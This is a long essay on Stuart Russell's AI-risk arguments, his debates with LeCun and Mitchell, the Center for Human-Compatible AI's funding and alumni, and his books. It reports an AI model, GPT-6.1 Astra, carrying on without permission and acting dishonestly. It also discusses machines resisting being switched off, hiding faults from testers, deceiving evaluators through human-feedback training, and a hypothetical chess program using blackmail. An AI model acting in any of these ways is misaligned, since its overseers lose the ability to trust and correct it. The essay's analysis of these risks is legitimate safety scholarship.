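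LeCun wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since engineers trained each one in advance and it could not then depart from what it had learned. That was a fair description in 2019, but companies now sell AI agents that choose their own steps through long tasks. One model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, carried on without permission although the company had not set out to make it do so, which supports Russell. But OpenAI noticed the fault and cancelled the release, as LeCun would have expected of competent engineers. The case does not show what would happen with a machine that could hide its faults from its testers.

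Russell and LeCun also both assumed that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers write down. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, once assumed the same and now calls it a misconception. He argues that rewards during training adjust a network's internal workings, and that the network may end up pursuing something other than the reward. If he is right, Russell's calculation describes an ideal optimizer but may not describe a trained network. This doesn't help LeCun's case, because the effect of a safeguard term would be just as uncertain.

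### Mitchell and what intelligence includes

In October 2019 Russell asked in the *New York Times* what would happen if a superintelligent system, told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, replied in the same newspaper with *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019). She argued that such a machine could not exist, because it would have to be far better than people at "general wisdom and social skills" and yet lack common sense.

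Mitchell reasoned that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system. Emotions, social judgment and a sense of self could be what makes general intelligence possible, even though they may look like obstacles to clear thinking. She thought a machine with general intelligence would have to develop in human society, and its goals would develop along with its values, so nobody could simply insert a goal from outside. She admitted that she could not prove this.

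Two years later, Mitchell (2021) gave more of the evidence in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She drew on research into embodied cognition, which suggests that even abstract ideas depend on the body and on emotion. However, this evidence comes from humans and shows how evolution built one kind of mind, and engineers may be able to build a mind differently.

Mitchell and Russell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time". Mitchell said it would be wrong to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task. Russell answered that a powerful system can have good or harmful goals, and that nobody knows how to write down "good" as a single function. According to the Computing Community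 Consortium, Mitchell also said that superintelligence was too far off to count as a short-term existential risk, and that surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems deserved attention now.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post about the episode, suggests that they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant having the power to steer the future towards almost any goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. The quarrel is only partly verbal, because a machine intelligent only in Russell's sense would be dangerous whatever it was called.

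But there is also the factual question of whether people can build general intelligence without common sense. Russell usually replies with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. For example, he says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. This does not answer the question, because Mitchell could accept that this is possible in principle and still maintain that every practical route to general intelligence brings common sense with it.

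The behaviour of recent language models suggests that she was largely right about understanding. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) found that modern models agreed closely with people and rarely with the machines in science fiction. It concludes that general ability "naturally yields common sense", which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. A current model asked to cut carbon dioxide is very unlikely to interpret the request as a wish for everyone to die.

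Russell had already answered this in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a program could subvert society without understanding the harm it was doing. Russell said that the machine might understand the harm perfectly well, but the harm would not count in its objective. A test of whether models share people's judgments cannot rule that out, since a model may know what people want and still do something else. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty, for example, is hard to explain as a failure to understand instructions.

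The same models are evidence against Mitchell's timetable. In 2019 she expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries", and in 2021 she said that nobody yet knew how to give machines common sense. She also cited Douglas Hofstadter's guess that a thinking computer might be no better than a person at adding, because its thinking would have no direct access to its circuits. A language model that can write and run a program avoids this limit by having the program do the sum.

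### The objections in chapter 6

Russell devotes chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, "The Not-So-Great Debate", to reasons people have given for not worrying. He adapted it for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In that version, Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, begins with some that he thinks hardly deserve an answer. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. He takes the following more seriously:

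| Objection | Who made it | Russell's answer |
|---|---|---|
| We can always switch it off. | Many AI researchers | A superintelligent machine will have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. |
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. | Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired* | Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and this has not protected them. |
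| Superhuman AI is probably impossible. | A report by AI100, a long-running study of AI | The report offers no evidence, and progress is fast. |
| It is too far away. | Andrew Ng, who compared it to overpopulation on Mars | When to start depends on how long the preparation takes. |
| Warnings ignore the benefits. | Etzioni; Mark Zuckerberg | Without control there will be no benefits. |
| A culture of safety will take care of it. | Steven Pinker | Such a culture consists of people pointing out what could fail. |

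The chapter also covers proposals to keep AI in a sealed box or merge people with machines. In *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, finds the chapter's answers to them convincing.

One of Russell's answers has a gap. He says that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo is superhuman only at Go. It can't protect its power supply, so anyone can end the game by pulling out the plug. To resist, a machine would need to know about its switch, be able to reach it, and be better than people at the contest to control it. A machine might be very useful, and even superhuman in many fields, before it met these conditions, and until then people could still switch it off.

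Russell made a better argument in the Facebook thread, where he remarked that people cannot switch off Facebook's recommendation system because it belongs to a corporation that profits from it. This obstacle does not depend on the machine being cunning. Alexander similarly argues that if thousands of AI systems are doing everything from driving cars to choosing what people read, boxing them all in is as impractical as boxing in electricity.

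The other gap is in his answer to "it is too far away". Russell again compares AI to an approaching asteroid, this time due in 2069. His reasoning amounts to a small formula:

latest safe start = T − D

Here T is the year of arrival and D is the number of years that preparation takes. If D is 20, work on the asteroid must begin by 2049. Nobody knows T for AI. If it could be any year from 2035 to 2100, then anyone who wants to be ready in every case should have started by 2015. Uncertainty about the date therefore supports Russell's argument.

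However, the formula assumes that early work will be useful. Astronomers can plan for an asteroid decades ahead because they know how it will move, whereas nobody in 2016 knew how a superhuman machine would work. A fair version of Ng's objection is that researchers could not yet prepare for such a machine because they could not describe it. Russell's own programme gives some support to each side. His group took nine years to get from its first assistance game to Minecraft, so preparation is slow. But by then companies had turned to language models, which the early work had not been designed for.

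### "AI denialists"

Russell asked in *IEEE Spectrum* for an end to "tribal name-calling", but he did some of it himself. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he spoke of "AI denialists", whose 25 to 30 distinct arguments "simply do not make any sense". He suspected that some researchers felt threatened by the idea of risk and looked for a reason not to think about it. He also called it "completely pathological" for people within AI to claim that the field would never succeed. A section in chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* is titled "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", and he writes that the remarks all come from well-known AI researchers.

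Yampolskiy (2021) also used such language in *AI Risk Skepticism*, listing "AI Risk Denialism" among his keywords and comparing doubters with people who reject other scientific findings. The comparison is overstated, because people who deny climate change reject a large body of measurements, while anyone judging superhuman AI in 2018 had to rely on arguments and small models, and surveys showed experts divided.

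The contempt also made Russell a less careful reader. He wrote that the AI100 report declared human-level or superhuman AI impossible, but the sentence he quoted described a "race of superhuman robots" as "probably" not possible. He treated nearly every objection as a defence mechanism, which made it harder to notice good ones, such as Mitchell's doubt that anyone could build superhuman intelligence without common sense.

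There is little evidence of how colleagues reacted to Russell's tone, and the clearest comes from LeCun. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". In the 2019 thread, LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid. Russell had not used the word, but he answered Zador in a similar tone, asking whether 2 + 2 no longer equals 4. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment, doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind. But LeCun had disagreed with Russell before the insult, so it may have lost Russell only goodwill.

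Alexander enjoyed the chapter, which he called "slightly troll-ish", and thought the weakest arguments deserved contempt. But he is not an AI researcher and already shared Russell's concern. Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that researchers stop listening when they hear a warning as an attack on their field. The word "denialist" is hard to hear as anything but an attack.

Vael Gates and a colleague came closest to measuring how researchers react to Russell. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, they asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety. Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine" ranked fifth, behind pieces by Jacob Steinhardt, Gates, Sam Bowman and John Schulman. The researchers tended to prefer technical writing by people in machine learning, and they disliked philosophy, speculation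 and an emphasis on fear. The sample is too small for the exact order to mean much, and Russell's essay is much more conciliatory than chapter 6.

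## What did the Center for Human-Compatible AI change?

Since 2016 Russell has led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which produces the kind of technical writing Vael Gates's respondents preferred. Gates studied for a doctorate there with the psychologist Tom Griffiths, one of CHAI's founders.

### A place to do the work

In 2014, a young researcher who worried about AI risk would have found it hard to work on. A doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, and a student who wants to spend that time on an unfamiliar subject needs a supervisor who will approve it, money to live on, conferences that will publish the results, and an employer who will value the work afterwards. MIRI could hire such a person but could not award a doctorate.

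CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, in a leading department, so its students work alongside people who build robots and train large networks. Russell (2020) explained in *Progress Report* that CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences because he did not want the work confined to a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". He listed "legitimacy building" as one of four goals for CHAI's dealings with other AI researchers.

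As part of a university, CHAI could help researchers get safety work through peer review, as it did with a proof begun at MIRI. Researchers there had conjectured that two programs able to inspect each other could come to cooperate. The difficulty is that the first program will cooperate only if it can verify that the second will, which depends on what the second can verify about the first, and so on without end. Andrew Critch began work at MIRI on a proof that programs with limited computing power can avoid this regress. He then took the proof through peer review while at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

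### The money and the funder's reasons

Russell had already tried the idea on a small scale. His grant from the Future of Life Institute was worth $342,727, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016). In spring 2016, he and the roboticist Anca Dragan taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" to about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates, and the group continued to meet weekly afterward.

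The larger sum came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. On 29 August 2016, CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell would lead the centre with Dragan, Griffiths and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Selman had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel.

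Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also expected those already working on safety to have more time for it, and wanted a well-funded centre at a major university to "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. Its study of how new fields form, then unfinished, suggested that successful philanthropic efforts very often included new academic centres. This evidence is limited because unsuccessful efforts may have founded centres too.

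Open Philanthropy also made the grant because of Russell himself. It knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that concerned it most, and it thought he had a good reputation throughout the field.

Open Philanthropy published almost no reservations about the centre. The closest it came was a forecast that gave the centre a 50% chance of meeting a fairly modest standard two years later: spending at least $2 million a year and having a reputation that at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered reasonably good. Berkeley staff reviewed the page before publication, which may partly explain why it contains so little criticism.

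The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell thought that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on.

### What CHAI did with it

Most of what is known about CHAI's activities comes from its own reports and notices:

| Year | People at the annual workshop | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | none held | Centre opens in August |
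| 2017 | 30 | First group of interns |
| 2018 | 50 | Graduate course on controlling artificial general intelligence |
| 2019 | 90 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | 150, online | Course with two philosophers and an economist; a record six new doctoral students |
| 2021 | over 150, online | Open Philanthropy renews its grant |
| 2022 | not reported | Separate workshop for 51 people with government funding |
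| 2023 | over 200 | Four students have finished doctorates in the past year |
| 2026 | about 250 invited | Tenth annual workshop |

In September 2020 Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff at the center. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, gave the same numbers but also announced eight new affiliates, so the numbers are a better guide to 2020 than to 2022. He reported 54 papers for the 18 months to the end of 2021. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, listed 32 papers but counted only those by student researchers.

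Many of the early papers extended assistance games. In inverse reward design, for example, the machine treats the objective its designers wrote down as evidence of what they want, and relies on it mainly in situations like those they had in mind. Another paper showed that a machine can learn about people's preferences from the state they left the world in. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably taken care not to knock it over.

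CHAI's students also attacked other people's systems. In a 2020 paper, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that made its opponent fail by behaving in ways that looked random. CHAI researchers later used the method to beat Go programs that outplay every human. They won with what Russell called "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". This supported his view that seemingly reliable systems may have serious hidden faults. It also weakened his comparison between switching off a superintelligent machine and beating AlphaGo.

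Russell was more candid about the off-switch game in his 2020 report than he had been with Alex Woodson that February. He conceded in the report that a machine can still resist being switched off if it is wrongly confident that it knows people's preferences. Ryan Carey had raised much the same objection. Russell still thought the off-switch paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made its assumptions easier to discuss.

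CHAI's influence on other researchers is harder to see in these reports. Russell wrote that a little over half the participants in the 2020 workshop said it had led them to change their work significantly. But CHAI invited people whom earlier participants had recommended, so many were probably sympathetic already. One of CHAI's students, Rohin Shah, reached a wider audience by starting a weekly newsletter on AI alignment research. By 2020 the newsletter had more than 1,700 subscribers, and its team had summarized almost 1,500 papers.

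### Where its people went

When CHAI opened, Russell said he wanted "to start training the researchers who will take this forward" (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). The best record of where those researchers went is *Our People*, CHAI's list of current and former members. In September 2026, some of its entries were years out of date, including one that listed a July 2018 move as upcoming. The posts below are the latest that CHAI lists, and some people may have moved on since.

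| Former student | Years as a doctoral student | Latest post listed |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
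| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Head of community, FAR.AI |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR.AI |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI |

Other alumni include Daniel Filan, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Lawrence Chan of METR, which tests the abilities of new AI models. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's doctoral students, works at Google DeepMind. Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

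As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell, who took a post at MIT, was the first person to join the faculty of a major university after giving a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's answer to them. His appointment matters most because later students could point to it when someone told them that the subject would ruin their career prospects.

Several former members now help run the AI safety community. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, hosted Russell's 2024 talk to safety researchers. Alex Turner was a research fellow at CHAI in 2022 and 2023 and then went to Google DeepMind. His doubts about how machines acquire goals also count against Russell's coffee robot argument, so CHAI evidently did not require its researchers to share Russell's view of the problem.

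The internship also became a way to join CHAI. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Michelle Li and Julian Yocum all interned there and later returned as doctoral students. The 2026 internship offered 12 to 16 weeks of research with a mentor and $5,000 a month for those who came to Berkeley, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*.

Russell wrote that six CHAI students completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. But one of the six destinations he listed, Oregon State University, is where Karthika Mohan went, and she was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI who already had a doctorate from UCLA.

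### Would it have happened anyway?

Some of CHAI's best-known work predates the centre. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues produced the first paper on assistance games under the Future of Life Institute grant, and Kumar could already describe the off-switch result in September 2016, a month after the centre opened. Russell said at the launch that the institute's money was "already leading to some surprising new ideas". Open Philanthropy's support therefore helped him develop ideas that he and his colleagues already had.

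The best-known alumni, Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Shah, would probably have become researchers without the centre, since they had all started their doctorates at Berkeley between 2012 and 2014. The centre may still have changed what they worked on. Shah was studying how to make computers write programs when he became convinced that safety mattered, and he joined CHAI in his fourth year. But Fisac's interest in safety began with the course Russell taught in 2016, before the grant.

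The case that the centre influenced students is stronger for those who arrived later, such as Gleave and Toyer. Russell reported that the Berkeley lab's admissions committee was seeing more applicants who mentioned CHAI, though he gave no numbers and several CHAI investigators sat on the committee. Even if he was right, some of those applicants would have found another way to work on safety.

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce the centre without substantial new money. He had about $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he had committed most of his existing funds or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition for these grants was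 strong, and it knew of no other likely large donor.

The figures support the funder's view that its money was essential, though any funder has an obvious reason to think so. Without the grant, Russell would probably have continued with a few students and a series of smaller awards. The annual workshops, the internships and the steady intake of doctoral students would have been much harder to sustain.

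### Dependence on one funder

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The total, which includes a change made in April 2024, comes to about $2.4 million a year. That is more than double the average under the first grant but far below the $7 million Russell had once hoped for.

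Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit. In July 2017 it gave BERI $403,890, partly to hire contractors and part-time staff to assist the centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Open Philanthropy said a later grant of $705,000 over two years covered more work with CHAI, including machine learning researchers whom BERI employed. It announced another grant of $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. Russell's assistant works at CHAI but is on BERI's payroll.

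CHAI depends, as Russell writes in his reports, on gifts from "independent donors", and Open Philanthropy gave far more than the others. By June 2022 it had given more than $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 95% of the money from these three. Its share would be lower if the total included other research grants and the salaries that universities pay their professors.

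Open Philanthropy influenced CHAI by choosing Russell and by being able to end most of the centre's funding with a single decision, but there is no sign that it told the centre what to study. The National Science Foundation's workshop in October 2022 was the first CHAI event with government money, so six years of publishing at the main conferences had done little to bring in the public funding that most computer science depends on.

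The five-year renewal ended around January 2026, and CHAI's current income is unclear. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was still supporting some CHAI investigators in February 2025. That month it recommended $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, and mentioned a recent grant to BERI for the same work.

### CHAI in 2026

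In September 2026 CHAI listed ten faculty members, seven research fellows and 21 graduate students, along with its staff, affiliates and interns. The number of active students is probably smaller, since half of the 20 doctoral students on the list started in 2021 or earlier and only one started in 2025.

The annual workshop has continued to grow. CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth, held at Asilomar in June 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) listed 15 subjects for posters, including the safety of language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), formal verification and AI governance. One of the 15 covered assistance games along with other kinds of collaboration between people and AI.

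CHAI's own research has spread out in a similar way. Of the ten possible mentors whose interests CHAI describes for its interns, only two describe work close to the original programme. Mark Bedaywi studies the obstacles to building machines that serve a user whose preferences are unknown at first, and Karim Abdel Sadek works on inverse reinforcement learning. Ben Plaut studies a related problem, how to train a model to detect unfamiliar situations and request help. The others work on subjects such as probabilistic reasoning, health care, interpretability, and the effects of social media on conflict.

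This variety makes CHAI more useful for training researchers but less likely to achieve its original aim. Russell founded the centre to turn the whole field away from fixed objectives, and by 2026 most of these mentors were working on something else.

### What the AI companies adopted

AI companies hired CHAI's students more readily than they adopted its methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind mainly developed reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like Russell's programme, it uses people's judgments to learn what they want. But companies then usually train the model to maximise the learned reward as if it were correct, whereas Russell wants the machine to remain uncertain about what people want.

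The two groups did work together. Gleave, Dennis and Russell wrote a paper with Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, another safety researcher, on how to measure the difference between two reward functions. Emmons helped show how training from human feedback can lead a model to deceive people when it sees more of a situation than they do. Such work can help a company find faults in its methods without replacing them.

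Alumni may have had more influence from inside the companies, where Shah and Toyer joined safety teams. But job titles don't show which decisions they changed, and companies were also hiring safety researchers who had never been at CHAI.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which Hendrycks and six colleagues presented in 2021, is probably the paper that companies used most among those Russell lists as CHAI publications. It introduced a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to mathematics, and for years companies quoted scores on it when they released new models. The test measures how much a model knows, not whether the model will do what people want.

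## What did his book for general readers and his revised textbook do?

CHAI's papers mostly reached people who already read machine learning research. Russell also wrote for two larger groups, general readers in *Human Compatible* (October 2019) and students in the fourth edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig (2020).

### One book for two audiences

*Human Compatible* has three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 explain what intelligence is in people and machines, and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the misuse of AI, the danger of losing control of it, and the objections of people who are not worried. Chapters 7 to 10 present Russell's remedy and its difficulties. In the preface, Russell writes that the book is for a general audience but that he hopes it will help in "convincing specialists in artificial intelligence to rethink their fundamental assumptions".

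In CHAI's 2020 report, Russell said he wanted the book to inform the public without sensationalism and to begin "converting the AI community to a new way of thinking". He had reason to worry about sensationalism. When someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive, he guessed within his children's lifetime and added that this was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had an article quoting him, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), a review in *Physics Today*, retells this story from the book.

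Russell kept the book readable by moving the technical background into forty pages of appendices, one each on search, logic, probability and learning. In the main text he explains his theory through stories about a robot called Robbie and its owner, Harriet. Specialists can recognise open research problems in some of these simple examples.

Scott Alexander describes one of them in *Book Review*. A robot has good evidence that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents. In fact she values it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

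P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about what she wants and *d* is what the robot has observed. If the robot never considered that her price might depend on the day, P(h) for that hypothesis is 0 and stays 0 whatever the robot sees. But if the robot allows for a different price at every minute of the year, it learns about only one minute from each observation. Russell says there is "no working example" of a machine that can solve this kind of problem. In 2017, Ryan Carey had similarly doubted that designers could give a machine a wide enough range of hypotheses.

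Russell also asks different things of the two audiences. In the preface, he asks specialists to rethink the foundations of their field, whereas he ends chapter 6 with a remark of Alexander's that "a couple of bright people" should probably start on the problem. The economist Robin Hanson focused more on the smaller request. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson took Russell to be saying that there is plenty of time and only a few people need to look into the matter. He quoted Russell's estimate of about eighty years, which Russell considered more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. The smaller request is easy to grant, but if nearly all of AI rests on the wrong model, a couple of bright people will not be enough to replace it.

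### What reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder, also helped publicize the book by recommending a $17,000 grant for a publicity firm, according to its *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. Daniel Dewey, who had written the 2015 research agenda with Russell and Max Tegmark, investigated the grant. Russell later counted reviews or extracts in at least eleven publications, including four in the *Financial Times*.

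Most newspaper reviews were favourable. Ian Sample of the *Guardian* called the book "convincing" and "the most important book on AI this year", and admired Russell's humour in writing about the possible end of civilization. James McConnachie of *The Times* found it fascinating but doubted that it suited a wide readership: "Its technical parts are too difficult, and its philosophical ones too easy." Mark Vernon disagreed in his *Church Times* review, *AI and forgetting being human*, and thought the book would satisfy general readers and specialists alike.

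Alexander valued the book partly as "an artifact", proof that leading scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. He considered Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* openly weird and Russell's book "bizarrely normal", though he found most of the same strange possibilities in both. He attributed the difference to the order of Russell's argument, which starts with familiar troubles such as social media and explains them as systems doing what people told them to do instead of what people wanted. Superintelligence, which comes later, then seems like an extension of the same problem.

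Alexander was less happy with chapter 4, on present misuses of AI. He thought Russell made deepfakes, biased algorithms and lost jobs sound terrifying while mentioning only in passing that the evidence for some of these harms was weak. By contrast, Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, praised Russell's treatment of current problems and his clear, funny writing, but thought too many people were writing about superintelligence when unjust algorithms and AI's energy use were more pressing. Dihal also wanted more on what AI already does well, such as improving weather forecasts. Because Russell had used present harms to make a future danger believable, he was open to criticism both from readers who doubted the harms and from readers who thought them more important.

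In *Nature*, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, rejected the book's main premise. He wrote that Russell "fails to convince" that a second intelligent species will ever arrive. Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie saw no intelligence in such a machine. Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection in the *New York Times* later that month. The example is weak, but Russell's answer to Rodney Brooks also applies here, since a machine might understand the harm and still give it no weight.

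Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later became a research fellow at CHAI, discussed the remedy more closely in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*. He called the explanation of instrumental goals "so, so good" and summarized Russell's programme as building a machine that is unsure of its reward, allows for human irrationality, and tries to satisfy the preferences of everyone on Earth. As Turner understood it, the machine would give less weight to people whose beliefs fit reality badly, and perhaps to motives such as envy. He saw changing preferences as an open problem, because a powerful machine will affect what people come to want and so needs some way to decide which changes to encourage.

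The idea of weighting people by the accuracy of their beliefs comes from a theorem by Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai. Russell, in *The Future of AI*, slides for a 2021 lecture, explains that when people disagree about the future, an efficient plan gives more weight over time to those whose predictions come true. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance, and a machine starts by giving their wishes equal weight. If it rains, the weights become

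Ann: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
Ben: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

so Ann's wishes now count four times as much as Ben's. Both would accept this rule in advance because each expects to be right. But afterwards Ben has less say over what the machine does, although he needs its help no less than before. The theorem explains why people might agree to such a rule without showing that the rule is fair.

Computer scientists outside AI safety wrote fewer of these reviews. One of them, John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, reviewed the book warmly for *Times Higher Education*. He picked out the final chapter, in which Russell cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* and argues that keeping people from depending too much on machines will require cultural change more than technology.

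### The Reith Lectures and the 2023 afterword

Russell reached his largest audience through the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual radio series that began in 1948. Earlier speakers include Bertrand Russell, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Stephen Hawking, and he was the first computer scientist to give the lectures. He spoke in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle in November, and the BBC broadcast the four lectures weekly in December on Radio 4 and the World Service. Russell put the audience in the tens of millions but gave no source. He also reported new translations of *Human Compatible* into Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Turkish and Ukrainian.

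Penguin reissued the book in Britain on 28 September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). Russell added a 26-page afterword on developments since 2019 and put it after the appendices. Readers therefore reach it only after ten chapters that explain the danger mainly through objectives that designers write down, an account that fits large language models less well. The publisher's description also refers to a future "coming sooner than we think", which fits poorly with Russell's earlier estimate of eighty years.

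### What changed in the textbook

In the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig discussed the danger mainly in the second-to-last chapter, where they cited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. In the fourth edition, they made the case themselves in the first chapter. They called the standard model a useful guide to research but "probably not the right model in the long run", because it assumes that people can give a machine a complete objective.

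That assumption holds for chess, which comes with a definition of winning, but not for a self-driving car. If the car's only objective is safety, it should stay in the garage, since every journey carries some risk from other drivers. So someone has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passengers' sake.

Russell and Norvig also explain why the field could overlook the problem for so long. When an experiment in a laboratory or simulator goes wrong, researchers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. This is harder once the system is deployed. Even a chess program could do harm if it were able to act beyond the board. With winning as its only objective, it might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to rustle papers while the opponent is thinking.

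Later in the chapter, Russell and Norvig consider whether researchers should stop work on AI and give up its benefits. They answer that people design superhuman AI, which is not "a black box that arrived from outer space", so if machines take control, the cause will be a design failure. In his 2013 Dulwich talk, Russell had compared superhuman AI to the arrival of aliens. The comparison impressed an audience of retired people but didn't suggest anything they could do. The idea of a design failure is more useful to students, who may go on to design the machines.

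### How much of the book still assumes a fixed objective

Russell and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that nearly all AI research has used the standard model, and they admit that nearly all the technical material in their revised textbook reflects that model.

The contents list in the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* shows about four pages on unknown preferences, three on inverse reinforcement learning and related methods, and three on the risks and benefits of AI. Together these are about 1% of some 1,050 pages of main text. The ethics section adds 19 pages, but the new edition also covers privacy, fairness and the future of work, according to Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the publisher's description. Even with all 19 included, the share is under 3%. This count leaves out some shorter passages without their own sections, including the one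 on assistance games.

Russell's 2021 lecture shows what rewriting the rest would involve. He went through the main branches of AI and listed what each one assumes that the designer knows:

| Branch of AI | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Search and planning | The goal, and the cost of each step towards it |
| Constraint satisfaction | The conditions a solution must meet |
| Markov decision processes, which model decisions with uncertain results | The reward for each step |
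| Supervised learning | The loss for each kind of mistake |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward for each step |
| Robotics | All of the above |

The old methods would still have a place. In the opening lecture of the same course, Russell and Song, in *CS 188*, call the standard model a special case of the new one. If θ stands for what a person might want, the usual formula for expected utility becomes

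EU(a) = Σ P(θ) × Σ P(s | a) × U(s; θ)

The first sum runs over everything the person might want, and the second over the possible outcomes of action *a*. When the machine is certain of one value of θ, this reduces to the ordinary formula.

Averaging over θ is not enough to make a machine cautious in the way Russell wants, however. Suppose a car can take a winding road in 20 minutes or a straight one in 25. There is a 30% chance that the passenger gets carsick on winding roads, which would be as bad for her as 30 extra minutes. The expected costs are:

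- Winding road: 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 29
- Straight road: 25
- Ask first, at a cost of 1: 1 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 25 = 22.5

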